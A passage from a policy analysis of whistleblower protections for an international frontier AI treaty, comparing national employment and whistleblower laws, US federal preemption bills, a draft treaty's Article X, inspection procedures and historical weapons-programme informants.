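| Japan | On objectively reasonable grounds | Employees, officers, freelancers and recent leavers | The company, for dismissal or discipline within a year of the report | Her job back and lost wages |
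| China | On grounds listed in statute | No general whistleblower law | The company must prove its ground for dismissal | Her job back, or double severance pay |

Suppose the engineer who reports the split training run has worked for her company for eight months, and the company dismisses her for "breach of confidentiality". In Germany both the ordinary dismissal rules and the whistleblower law would help her. In Denmark she has not worked there long enough for the ordinary rule to apply, so she needs the whistleblower law. In Britain she would have to prove that her report was the main reason for the dismissal. A tribunal can order the company to keep paying her, but only if she applies within seven days and looks likely to win. In China the company would have to prove that she seriously breached its rules, and a broadly written confidentiality rule might be enough.

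Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 has two features that a treaty could use. It protects reports of a danger to any individual's health or safety, even if fewer than 50 lives are at risk and no law has been broken. It also applies wherever the wrongdoing happened and whichever country's law governs it, so an engineer in London could report a training run in Texas. The Act does not cover job applicants outside the health service or people who are genuinely in business for themselves, which excludes some outside testers.

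Japan strengthened its Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 December 2026. If a company dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of a report, the court now presumes retaliation. A manager who dismisses or disciplines someone because of a report can go to prison for up to six months, and the company can be fined up to ¥30 million, roughly $200,000. Neither the presumption nor the criminal penalty covers a transfer to a dead-end job, which is a common way to punish staff in Japan because dismissing them is difficult.

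Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers only breaches of several hundred listed laws, and only if the breach can lead to a criminal penalty or an administrative fine. Japan's 2025 AI promotion law imposes no penalties on developers, so a breach of it would not count. If Japan implemented a treaty through guidance, as it has mostly done for AI so far, the Act might not protect an engineer who reported a violation. To bring such reports under the Act, Japan would need to implement the treaty through a listed law that penalizes violations.

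### Official encouragement in China

The Chinese government encourages insiders to report companies. In 2019 the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for a "whistleblower" system with rewards and strict protection for people who reveal serious violations. Market regulators can pay up to 1 million yuan for such information. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems, and the Cybersecurity Law requires officials to keep confidential the names of people who report network threats.

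These rules fit one part of a treaty's task quite well, since Beijing has its own reasons to find out whether a developer is hiding something from it. Ordinary labour law also helps, because labour arbitration is free and a court charges 10 yuan for a labour case.

The protection is weakest when a report embarrasses officials. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group about a new SARS-like illness. The authorities withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of Covid-19. He was not reporting his employer to a regulator, so the case does not directly test the rules above, but it shows how officials may treat an early warning. China's secrecy law gives them another reason to punish one. Chinese judges work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and in 2017 Zhou Qiang, then chief justice, publicly rejected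 judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. An engineer whose company had concealed a training run from Beijing might win in a Chinese court, but it is hard to see how she could win if Beijing had approved the run.

Even in a good case, a senior AI researcher would receive very little money for their level of pay. Severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and for high earners the statute caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage. Double severance after two years of service would be four months of capped pay.

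### The EU's attempt at a common standard

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is the most serious attempt so far to give whistleblowers similar protection in many countries. It gave the 27 member states two years, until 17 December 2021, to pass laws implementing it. In January 2022 the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of them because they had passed none or only some of the required laws by the deadline.

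In February 2023 the Commission referred Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain to the Court of Justice. Six of these eight states passed laws by the end of June. The threat of fines probably hurried some of them, although Spain's parliament voted the day after the referral and was plainly ready to act anyway. Estonia and Poland followed in 2024, so the Directive reached every member state almost three years late.

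The Court fined Poland first, in April 2024, with a lump sum of €7 million and €40,000 for each further day of delay. On 6 March 2025 it fined five more states a total of about €39 million. Germany had to pay €34 million, which works out at

$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000}{562 \text{ days}} \approx €60{,}000$$

for each day between the deadline and the day its law took effect. Czechia paid €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 plus a daily penalty, and Luxembourg €375,000.

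These fines punished states for failing to pass a complete law and notify the Commission of it. If a state passes a faulty law, the Commission normally has to win one case to establish the fault and a second before the Court can impose a fine, so faulty laws take longer to correct than missing ones. In July 2024 the Commission reported that the member states had adopted the Directive's main provisions but many had fallen short on important points, including which breaches a person may report, the conditions for protection, immunity from liability and penalties for retaliation.

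A state can comply with the Directive and still offer less protection than others, as Germany did with its late law. To get the law through the upper house, a mediation committee removed compensation for distress and cut the maximum fine for retaliation from €100,000 to €50,000. Denmark went further than the Directive required by covering "other serious matters" as well as breaches. A tester in Copenhagen who warned of a dangerous but lawful model would have a good argument that the law protects her, but a tester in Munich probably would not.

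The EU got these results with a full-time enforcement body, a court that can fine governments, and national judges who must interpret their own law in line with the Directive and can ask that court what the Directive means. A frontier AI treaty would probably have none of these. Its members would also differ more than EU states, which already required valid reasons for dismissal in some form. The record suggests that a treaty clause would produce late and uneven laws even among willing governments, and no law at all in some member countries.

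### Staff in other countries

Frontier developers work across borders, and an employee's rights usually depend on where she is. California's whistleblower rules are in its Labor Code, and LawAI points out that they cover only employees whose contract is under California law. A company cannot easily avoid the rules by choosing another state's law for people who live and work in California. Since 2017, another section of the code has let these employees cancel such a contract term unless their own lawyer negotiated it. Employees who live or work elsewhere don't have this protection.

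xAI, for example, trains models in Memphis. Tennessee's whistleblower statute protects an employee only if the company dismissed her *solely* because she refused to take part in illegal activity or to keep quiet about it. Under California's test, a report that merely contributed to the dismissal can be enough. A technician in Memphis who noticed that two logged runs had produced one model could therefore lose a case that a colleague in Palo Alto would win on the same evidence.

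In the EU and in Britain, which kept the EU rule after leaving, an employment contract may name any country's law but cannot remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee normally works. An engineer in Dublin keeps those Irish protections even if her contract names California law. An employee's protection therefore depends on where she works, and some countries offer little. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Zurich. Switzerland is outside the EU, and the lower house of its parliament rejected a whistleblower bill in 2019 and again in 2020. A Swiss employer who dismisses someone abusively owes at most six months' pay and does not have to reinstate them.

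American law rarely fills such gaps in other countries. Siemens dismissed Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer in China, after he objected internally to suspected bribery in sales of medical equipment to North Korea and China. He sued in New York under the Dodd-Frank Act, since Siemens had shares on an American exchange. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against him because all the events had happened abroad and Congress had not clearly extended the Act's ban on retaliation beyond the United States.

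Companies can also send sensitive work to outside firms in other countries. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a contractor whose staff in Kenya labelled violent and abusive text for use in a safety filter. Those workers were employed by Sama, not OpenAI, and Kenya had no general whistleblower law. They saw disturbing material but no training logs, so they could not have reported a treaty violation. If a company outsourced model evaluations in the same way, the staff doing them might see evidence of a violation but would not be covered by California law, the AWPA or the EU Directive. The company would be much more likely to do this to save money than to avoid whistleblowers, but the effect on the staff would be the same.

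A treaty could reduce these gaps by requiring each member to protect everyone who works in its territory, and to let anyone who works for a developer based there, directly or through a contractor, sue the developer in its courts. An engineer working in Switzerland for an American company could then sue in the United States even if Switzerland stayed out of the treaty. Governments may dislike applying their employment law abroad. Companies could face two claims over one dismissal, though a rule that deducts any money already won would deal with this. The clause should also adopt the British rule that protection does not depend on where the wrongdoing happened.

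### Losing a visa with a job

A foreign employee may have to leave the country before any court hears her case. Ganz and Koch write that non-citizens make up a large share of the AI workforce in the United States and that a dismissed whistleblower's visa "will be revoked". That slightly overstates the speed, since most H-1B workers get the 60 days described earlier, but a lawsuit takes far longer than that.

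Other countries allow similar periods. Britain normally gives sponsored workers 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave. Holders of the EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified staff, may be unemployed for three months, or six once they have held the card for two years. Japan can withdraw a work-based status if the holder goes three months without doing the work it was granted for. These periods apply to anyone who loses a job, and a pending retaliation claim does not usually extend them.

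A manager can lawfully mention that the company is reviewing its visa sponsorships, and an engineer with children in a local school will understand the threat. If the family has to leave the country, a generous award of back pay two years later does not restore their life there. For some employees, the visa is therefore a stronger reason to stay quiet than the equity.

Ganz and Koch propose temporary lawful presence for a whistleblower if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct she reported took place. It would be better to require reasonable cause to believe that she faced retaliation. An engineer might report a split training run on good evidence and then learn that the two models were unrelated. The reasonable-belief standard would still protect her job, but she could fail Ganz and Koch's test because there would no longer be reasonable cause to believe the violation had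 happened.

A treaty clause could require each state to let a foreign worker stay and work until the first court decision on her claim, provided that a judge first finds some evidence of retaliation. Immigration ministries would worry about invented claims, but the judge's early check addresses most of that concern, and few people would be involved.

### Federal bills that would override state law

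The United States could sign the treaty, pass an implementing law and leave Californians with less protection than they have now, because federal law prevails over state law where Congress intends it to. Some members of Congress have been trying to replace state AI laws with a single national standard.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order does not repeal any state law, because only Congress or a court can override one. In the same month Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other whistleblower groups urged Congress to pass AWPA as a federal floor "in addition,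 and never instead". They argued in their letter that a law protecting people who report violations is worth little if Congress has removed the rules in question, and the same applies to any treaty.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined a federal ban on retaliation with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, and create national whistleblower standards.

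Those standards would have been lower than California's in some respects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft protected employees who reported violations of federal AI laws, but it did not require developers to notify staff of their rights or provide an anonymous internal channel, as the California and Illinois laws do. On that description, it also did not protect employees who warned of a catastrophic risk when no law had been broken. It is debatable whether the draft would have overridden SB 53's ban on retaliation, because a rule about dismissing staff does not obviously regulate model development. In the LawAI commentary *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance as written.

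The sponsors then divided the package into eleven bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They put the safety rules, but not the whistleblower section, into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, contains no ban on retaliation.

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Although it refers to "new substantive obligations", the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, names three existing laws as targets: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Laws that apply generally and do not single out AI developers would stand.

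SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive, since it concerns how a company treats its employees and not what the company discloses, has audited or reports to the state. SB 53's internal reporting channel is less secure. It requires a company to update an anonymous reporter on its investigation, and a developer could argue that such an update is a disclosure about risk management to an "other person", which the bill's definition of transparency includes. California's requirements to publish a safety framework and report incidents would probably be the clearest losses.

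A California employee would still be protected when reporting violations of the new federal duties, because section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law. An employee in Georgia would not have this protection, even though the same duties would apply there. The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, including loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. It would set up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report such an incident to the Commerce Department, which would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. If the Georgia employee used the channel and her company found out, nothing in the bill would stop the company from dismissing her.

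The case for overriding state laws is reasonable in general but much weaker for bans on retaliation. The bill aims to create a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Fifty different formats for incident reports would waste engineers' time, but a developer can comply with every state's ban on retaliation by punishing nobody for reporting.

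The outcome is undecided. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarised on 1 December, Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would require developers to protect whistleblowers but would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, enters the House in January with federal AI whistleblower protections on his agenda, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

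A treaty could forbid states from using it as a reason to reduce existing protection. Article 25 of the EU Directive contains such a rule, and Ganz and Koch recommend stating in new AI laws that they add to existing protections. Such a rule would give opponents of a weak federal bill a good argument, but it would not bind Congress very firmly, because in American courts a later federal statute prevails over an earlier treaty.

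### What a treaty clause can and cannot reach

Several of the differences in the table come from wording that a treaty can settle. It could list the forms of retaliation, as Article 19 of the Directive does. That article has fifteen entries, including blacklisting, poor references and early termination of a supplier's contract. A list for AI companies should add lost equity, withdrawn visa sponsorship and loss of access to models. Japan's omission of transfers shows why the burden-of-proof rule should apply to every item on the list, not only to dismissal.

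The clause could also state who must prove the motive for a dismissal, void any waiver of the right to report, and let courts order interim pay. It should apply from the first day of employment, which would remove the problem of Britain's two-year wait. The United States would find it hard to accept a clause that looked like a general requirement of valid reasons for dismissal, so the text should make clear that employers may still dismiss people for any other lawful reason or for none.

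Legal costs are harder for a treaty to address. British tribunals rarely order the losing side to pay the winner's lawyer, and German labour courts do not do so at first instance, so an employee can win and still be out of pocket. A treaty could require the employer to pay if she wins, but that would not help her pay a lawyer at the start. A state fund could help with that, but parliament would have to finance it every year and might prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Many German employees have legal costs covered by a trade union or insurance. A researcher in California is more likely to look for a lawyer who takes a share of the award, and that lawyer may decline a strong case if the loss is small.

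How long a whistleblower waits for a judgment depends on the number of judges. Japan's labour tribunals aim to finish within three hearings and usually take about three months, while British claimants often wait more than a year. A treaty could easily set a deadline for judgments, but an overloaded system could not meet it.

A treaty clause cannot make a court independent. Even if China adopted the strongest clause, its judges would still answer to the party that governs the country. Judges elsewhere may also defer to a government that calls a project vital to national security, and the treaty would matter most for those projects. Other members could only watch for signs that a country's courts were not independent. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities publish anonymised figures on the reports they receive, the outcomes and the time taken. A treaty could require the same figures on retaliation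 claims from each country. A state with several large developers and no successful claim in five years would need to explain why, although the figures alone would not show whether its courts never rule for employees or its companies never punish them.

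## Reporting to an international body

An engineer who reports a violation to her own government may be reporting it to the people who approved it. A treaty could instead let her report directly to the treaty body, and oblige other members to take her in if she had to flee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) includes a draft treaty that would do both. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scher also co-wrote the survey of verification methods described at the start.

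The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it can be built safely. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. An international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor compliance and answer to an Executive Council whose first two members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

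### What Article X would protect

Article X protects people who in good faith provide "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, such as an electrician who wired an undeclared data centre. Relatives and close associates have the same protection if they help with the disclosure or are at risk because of it.

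The article also covers activities that break no rule but pose a serious risk of human extinction. This standard is simpler than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which lists pathways, but much harder to meet. A tester's finding that a lawful model could help terrorists kill 10,000 people would probably not meet it.

Article X protects employees only if they give the information to the coalition or to a member state, which can be a foreign government that has joined the treaty. An engineer who warns only her manager or goes to a newspaper is not protected.

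Most whistleblower laws list forms of employer retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion and blacklisting. Article X also lists criminal charges, visa cancellation, imprisonment, restrictions on movement and physical violence. Members must both prohibit and prevent these acts. Any contract term that purports to limit a protected disclosure is void, including terms in non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements.

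The Technical Body would run a confidential channel that also accepts anonymous reports, and members would set up national channels "interoperable" with it, a term the draft does not define. If it means that a report filed in one channel also appears in the other, this would help an engineer whose company is deceiving her government, since the national authority could not quietly suppress her report. But if the government itself were responsible for the wrongdoing, sharing the report would endanger her because the government would see it.

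A more serious problem is that the identity rules can conflict with the rule on sharing information. The Technical Body and the members may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and an unauthorised disclosure is a treaty violation. But the article also requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret Chinese project, the body might have to send her report to Beijing. The draft does not specify which rule prevails. Removing her name might not be enough, since the details could still identify her. An exception for whistleblowers' reports, at least until inspectors had visited the site, would fix this.

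Members must also offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, give them safe-conduct travel documents and help arrange secure transit. The travel documents matter because a government can cancel a passport. The United States cancelled the passport of Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor who had leaked secret surveillance files, and he then spent more than a month in a Moscow airport.

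Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for whistleblower protections. Satellites and intelligence services may miss a project inside a military facility, but people working on the project may fear superintelligence and want to report what they know. The possibility of such a report may also deter a state from starting a project. Scher and colleagues also want to avoid repeating the nuclear safeguards system's lack of protection for informants.

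### If a state punishes the whistleblower

Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. The Executive Council could respond by requiring extra monitoring, demanding that the state give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending what the draft calls Protective Actions, which can include military force. These measures are much stronger than anything in the treaties already in force. But only a member state may raise a concern, so an imprisoned engineer would need another government to take up her case.

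The Council would then have to find a violation. Its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and a finding of violation would presumably count as one, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft is therefore strongest against members that are not on the Council. It also gives the whistleblower no compensation and does not settle who must prove why she lost her job. A government could insist that it had prosecuted her for leaking secrets and not for reporting a violation. The draft therefore needs to be combined with national rules on proof and remedies.

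Article X mentions incentives but does not offer money. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that states could pay legitimate whistleblowers, but worry that this could look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The Council's members fund the Technical Body, so if it rewarded an American for exposing an American violation, China would pay part of the reward.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends financial incentives and cites the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions that their tips produce. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customer funds, and the SEC later awarded three whistleblowers $83 million. A percentage formula would not transfer easily, because the draft does not fine states, so there would be no fines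 to take a percentage of. Members could instead agree to compensate whistleblowers for what they had lost, such as pay and shares. This would be easier to defend, though it might still come to millions of dollars for a senior engineer.

### Meeting a verifier in person

A state hiding a violation may watch its engineers too closely for them to report through a secure website. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose regular meetings in person. The verifying side would secure an office near the workplace, and the inspected state would have to send relevant staff there from time to time, so a visit would not reveal who had reported. Scher and Thiergart similarly want inspectors to interview AI staff in neutral settings with guarantees of safety.

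The two sides would agree beforehand on what staff may disclose. Staff could describe a suspected violation and tell inspectors where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code outside a protected system. The verifier could also show an employee the declarations about her own work. The engineer in the split-run example would see the work registered as two unrelated projects and could point out that they had produced one model. Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging reports through training, a workplace culture that supports whistleblowers, financial rewards, and asylum or refugee status.

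All this requires the inspected state's cooperation. Even a government that agreed to the visits could give the secret work to a small, loyal group and leave them off the list, although people on the list might notice who was missing.

Such interviews can be hard to conduct, as they were in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and to take them and their families abroad to do so. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, was reluctant to move people abroad and remarked that his team was not a defection agency. No scientist is known to have left Iraq for an interview before the invasion the following March. The Council had imposed the arrangement on a hostile government under threat of war, so it is a poor guide to how an agreed treaty would work, though an engineer in a police state might be just as frightened under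 a treaty.

### From a report to an inspection

Under the draft, a report would go to a division of the Technical Body that combines it with intelligence from member states. A member could raise the matter with the accused state, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could then ask for more information or order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime officials from other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

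If the Council acted at once, inspectors could arrive about a week after a member first raised the concern. A 74-day training run like the one in the earlier example would still be going on, but the operator could delete its logs in much less than a day without any vehicle leaving the site. The whistleblower's evidence would therefore be useful during the inspection as well as before it. If she had reported the cryptographic fingerprint of a saved model, inspectors would know which file to ask for and could tell if someone had replaced it.

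The inspection may never happen, though, because the Council has to approve it by consensus. China and the United States, where companies train most of the leading models, could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Britain and the United Arab Emirates could not unless they joined the Council. The veto would do less harm where a company had deceived its own government, since the Chinese government, for example, might want to know what a Chinese developer was hiding. The accused state must also approve the individual inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

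Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. That rule would not work on a council with two members, because if the accused state could not vote, the accuser alone could approve every inspection it wanted.

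An independent judge could avoid both problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The state would still influence the choice of judge, but it would agree to the appointment before anyone had accused it of anything. The paper adds that AI research may be harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips, which makes searches based on insiders' reports more important.

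Even a good voting rule would not guarantee inspections. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly because of intelligence from a member state. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could at least learn something from that refusal. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a state is in violation if it refuses to cooperate, but a veto under the consensus rule would be legal.

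Even if consensus blocked an inspection, a member could still act alone. Article XII of the draft lets any member take Protective Actions, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These are a last resort, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. An insider's report might be part of the evidence for an attack, so even a suspected government could be safer if the inspection went ahead.

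### Three people who reported on weapons programmes

No treaty protected the three best-known insiders who exposed secret weapons programmes in the late Cold War and just after it. Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that hid much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such weapons since 1975. The convention had no inspectorate and no clause on informants. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

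In October 1989, on a business trip to France, Pasechnik contacted British officials, who took him to England. He told them about research on antibiotic-resistant plague and said the programme was about ten times larger than Western analysts had thought. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where the hosts concealed a good deal. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

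That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed to more visits, but they stopped in the mid-1990s and foreign experts never got into the main military laboratories. Pasechnik's account led to the first visits, but the collapse of the Soviet Union probably had more to do with Yeltsin's admission than he did. Pasechnik worked in Britain until his death in 2001.

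Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, went public instead. In September 1992, just after negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and a fellow chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that Russia had secretly developed a new, more powerful nerve agent. The security service arrested Mirzayanov in October and accused him of revealing state secrets. His trial began behind closed doors in 1994, but prosecutors dropped the case that March after protests in Russia and abroad.

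The new agents belonged to a family now known as Novichok. The convention took effect in 1997 and banned all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, but its lists, which determine what states must declare and inspectors routinely check, did not include Novichok agents. Members added them only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. When Mirzayanov told the public about the agents in 1992, the body that now enforces the convention did not yet exist, so he had no international body to tell.

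Mordechai Vanunu, the Dimona technician, received the harshest punishment. In 1988 an Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage, although he had given his evidence to a newspaper, not a foreign state. After his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission. Experts who studied his photographs concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most earlier estimates. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having any, and his disclosure led to no inspection.

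Only Pasechnik's information brought foreign experts to the suspected sites, and only he was abroad and under another government's protection before anyone at home knew what he had said. Three famous cases cannot show how such reports usually turn out, because we would probably never hear of a scientist the authorities stopped in time, but they do show where the draft would help. Article X would have covered Pasechnik, who gave his information to a state that belonged to the relevant treaty, but not Mirzayanov and Vanunu, who went to the press. They might have used a treaty body's confidential channel first if one had existed, though for Vanunu this would have required Israel to join the treaty.

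### Why refugee law may not be enough

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Scher and colleagues see the convention as a possible basis for granting whistleblowers asylum, but expect that states may need to amend it or add a supplementary agreement to cover people who report AI violations.

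The engineer's first difficulty is leaving her country. The convention does not oblige any state to give her a visa or bring her to safety, and most countries accept asylum claims only from people already on their territory. Vanunu sought asylum in Norway after his release from prison. The Norwegian government refused, saying he had to apply from inside Norway, but Israel would not let him leave.

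If she gets out, she must link her fear to one of the five reasons. Her government will say that it wants to prosecute her under an ordinary secrecy law, which is not usually persecution. She could reply that it is punishing her for a political opinion. Courts in the United States and Canada have accepted that exposing official corruption can express a political opinion, so this argument might succeed if her government ordered the violation. It is weaker if she reported her employer for commercial cheating and had never criticised the state. The decision may also take years, during which her relatives at home are exposed to pressure.

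The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for taking in people with sensitive knowledge operated outside refugee law. A 1949 US law lets up to 100 people a year, plus their immediate families, settle in the United States if officials consider it in the interest of national security or essential to intelligence work. In 1992 Congress offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in advanced weapons. Both laws were quick to apply because applicants did not have to prove persecution. But the United States chose whom to admit for its own benefit, so a frightened engineer with little intelligence value had no right to admission.

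A treaty could combine the speed of those laws with a firm duty. Each member would issue residence permits to anyone the treaty body certified as a whistleblower at risk, and to her family, without deciding whether she was a refugee. Embassies would have to accept applications, because she might otherwise be unable to leave her country. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, the draft treaty described earlier, also included a right of asylum, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Protecting Whistleblowers*.

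The duty to shelter whistleblowers would be politically awkward for both Council members. China would have to shelter an American who had exposed an American violation, and the United States would have to do the same for a Chinese engineer. Each would suspect the other of recruiting the whistleblower. Certification by the treaty body might reduce that suspicion, as might resettlement in a third country with no frontier developer.

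### When a report abroad is espionage

In the United States, the Espionage Act makes it a crime to give national defence information to a foreign government or any of its citizens, if the person intends or has reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. An inspector from the treaty body would usually be a foreign citizen, so reporting a classified training project to one could be an offence under the Act, even if the employee only wanted her country to comply with the treaty. American courts have generally not allowed a public-interest defence.

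Sharing commercial information is risky too. Under the Economic Espionage Act, anyone who steals a trade secret knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls faces up to 15 years in prison. The trade-secret immunity described earlier does not mention international officials, so an engineer who could safely give the log entries to a California prosecutor might commit a crime by giving them to the treaty body.

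China's rules are at least as strict. Article 111 of its Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation outside the country, such as a treaty body in Geneva or Vienna. The sentence is normally five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. Chinese authorities also have wide discretion over what counts as a state secret, so an engineer might not know her evidence was secret until after her arrest.

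The draft's ban on criminal retaliation is meant to stop such prosecutions, but a court would still have to apply the espionage statute until the legislature changed it. *Whistleblower Protections and International Law*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, describes a similar gap in anti-corruption law, where people the state does not recognise as "reporting persons" can face prosecution for revealing state secrets. The treaty could require each member to provide that "a person who gives the treaty body information about a suspected violation, through the body's designated channel, commits no offence under secrecy, espionage or trade-secret law by doing so."

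That is a large concession, but it has a limited precedent. Many states have already agreed that nuclear inspectors may interview plant operators. An operator who answers their questions is not spying, because the government has consented to the conversation. The treaty would extend this consent to conversations the government did not arrange.

### Spying and planted reports

Governments would object that such a clause would allow a rival's intelligence service to recruit their engineers. They would have good grounds, because the draft protects a report to any member state, presumably including its intelligence service, and the Technical Body passes everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments. Wasil and colleagues classify whistleblowers, along with satellite images, as "national technical means", methods that a state can use without the other side's approval.

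Baker and colleagues answer that a formal programme differs from espionage because both sides consent to it. The inspected state knows the meetings take place and has agreed to the questions. It can also ask its own staff afterwards whether the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. This answer is convincing for reports to the treaty body, but it does not apply to an engineer who secretly meets a foreign intelligence officer.

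A treaty could therefore give immunity from prosecution only to people who use the body's own channel. A member state could still shelter someone who had gone to its intelligence service, as Britain did with Pasechnik, but that person's home state would not have promised not to prosecute. Some whistleblowers would lose protection under this rule, particularly if they could not reach the channel in time. But governments would be much more likely to sign such a treaty, and foreign intelligence services will try to recruit AI engineers with or without one.

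Governments also fear planted reports. A state could persuade a rival's employee to falsely report a secret training run so that inspectors would enter a data centre and learn how it works. Individuals can also make false reports on their own. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany known to intelligence agencies as "Curveball", told German officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story in its case for war at the UN in February 2003. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

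Asylum and rewards give people a reason to lie, so the treaty should guard against false reports. Baker and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers only when someone independent has confirmed their allegations. They also propose responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation of the facility or staff concerned, and then more intrusive checks only if doubt remains. They would reserve a temporary shutdown of the computers for emergencies, since it could cost the company a great deal. The draft also allows inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and its cap of 20 challenge inspections a year would stop a rival from using false reports to keep a country under constant inspection.

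Asylum is harder to make conditional on a report being confirmed, because a truthful whistleblower may need to leave before anyone can check her story. Members could grant temporary protection at once and withdraw it if she knowingly lied, but let her stay if she made an honest mistake.

In February 2003, UN inspectors searched the site in Iraq that Janabi had named and found nothing to support his story. The United States still went to war about six weeks later. An AI treaty that let members attack based on credible evidence could repeat this mistake. Article XII should therefore require that, except in an emergency, inspectors have a chance to check an insider's claim before members attack. A state that refuses to let inspectors in should not be able to object that the claim was never checked.

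## Whether protection brings violations to light

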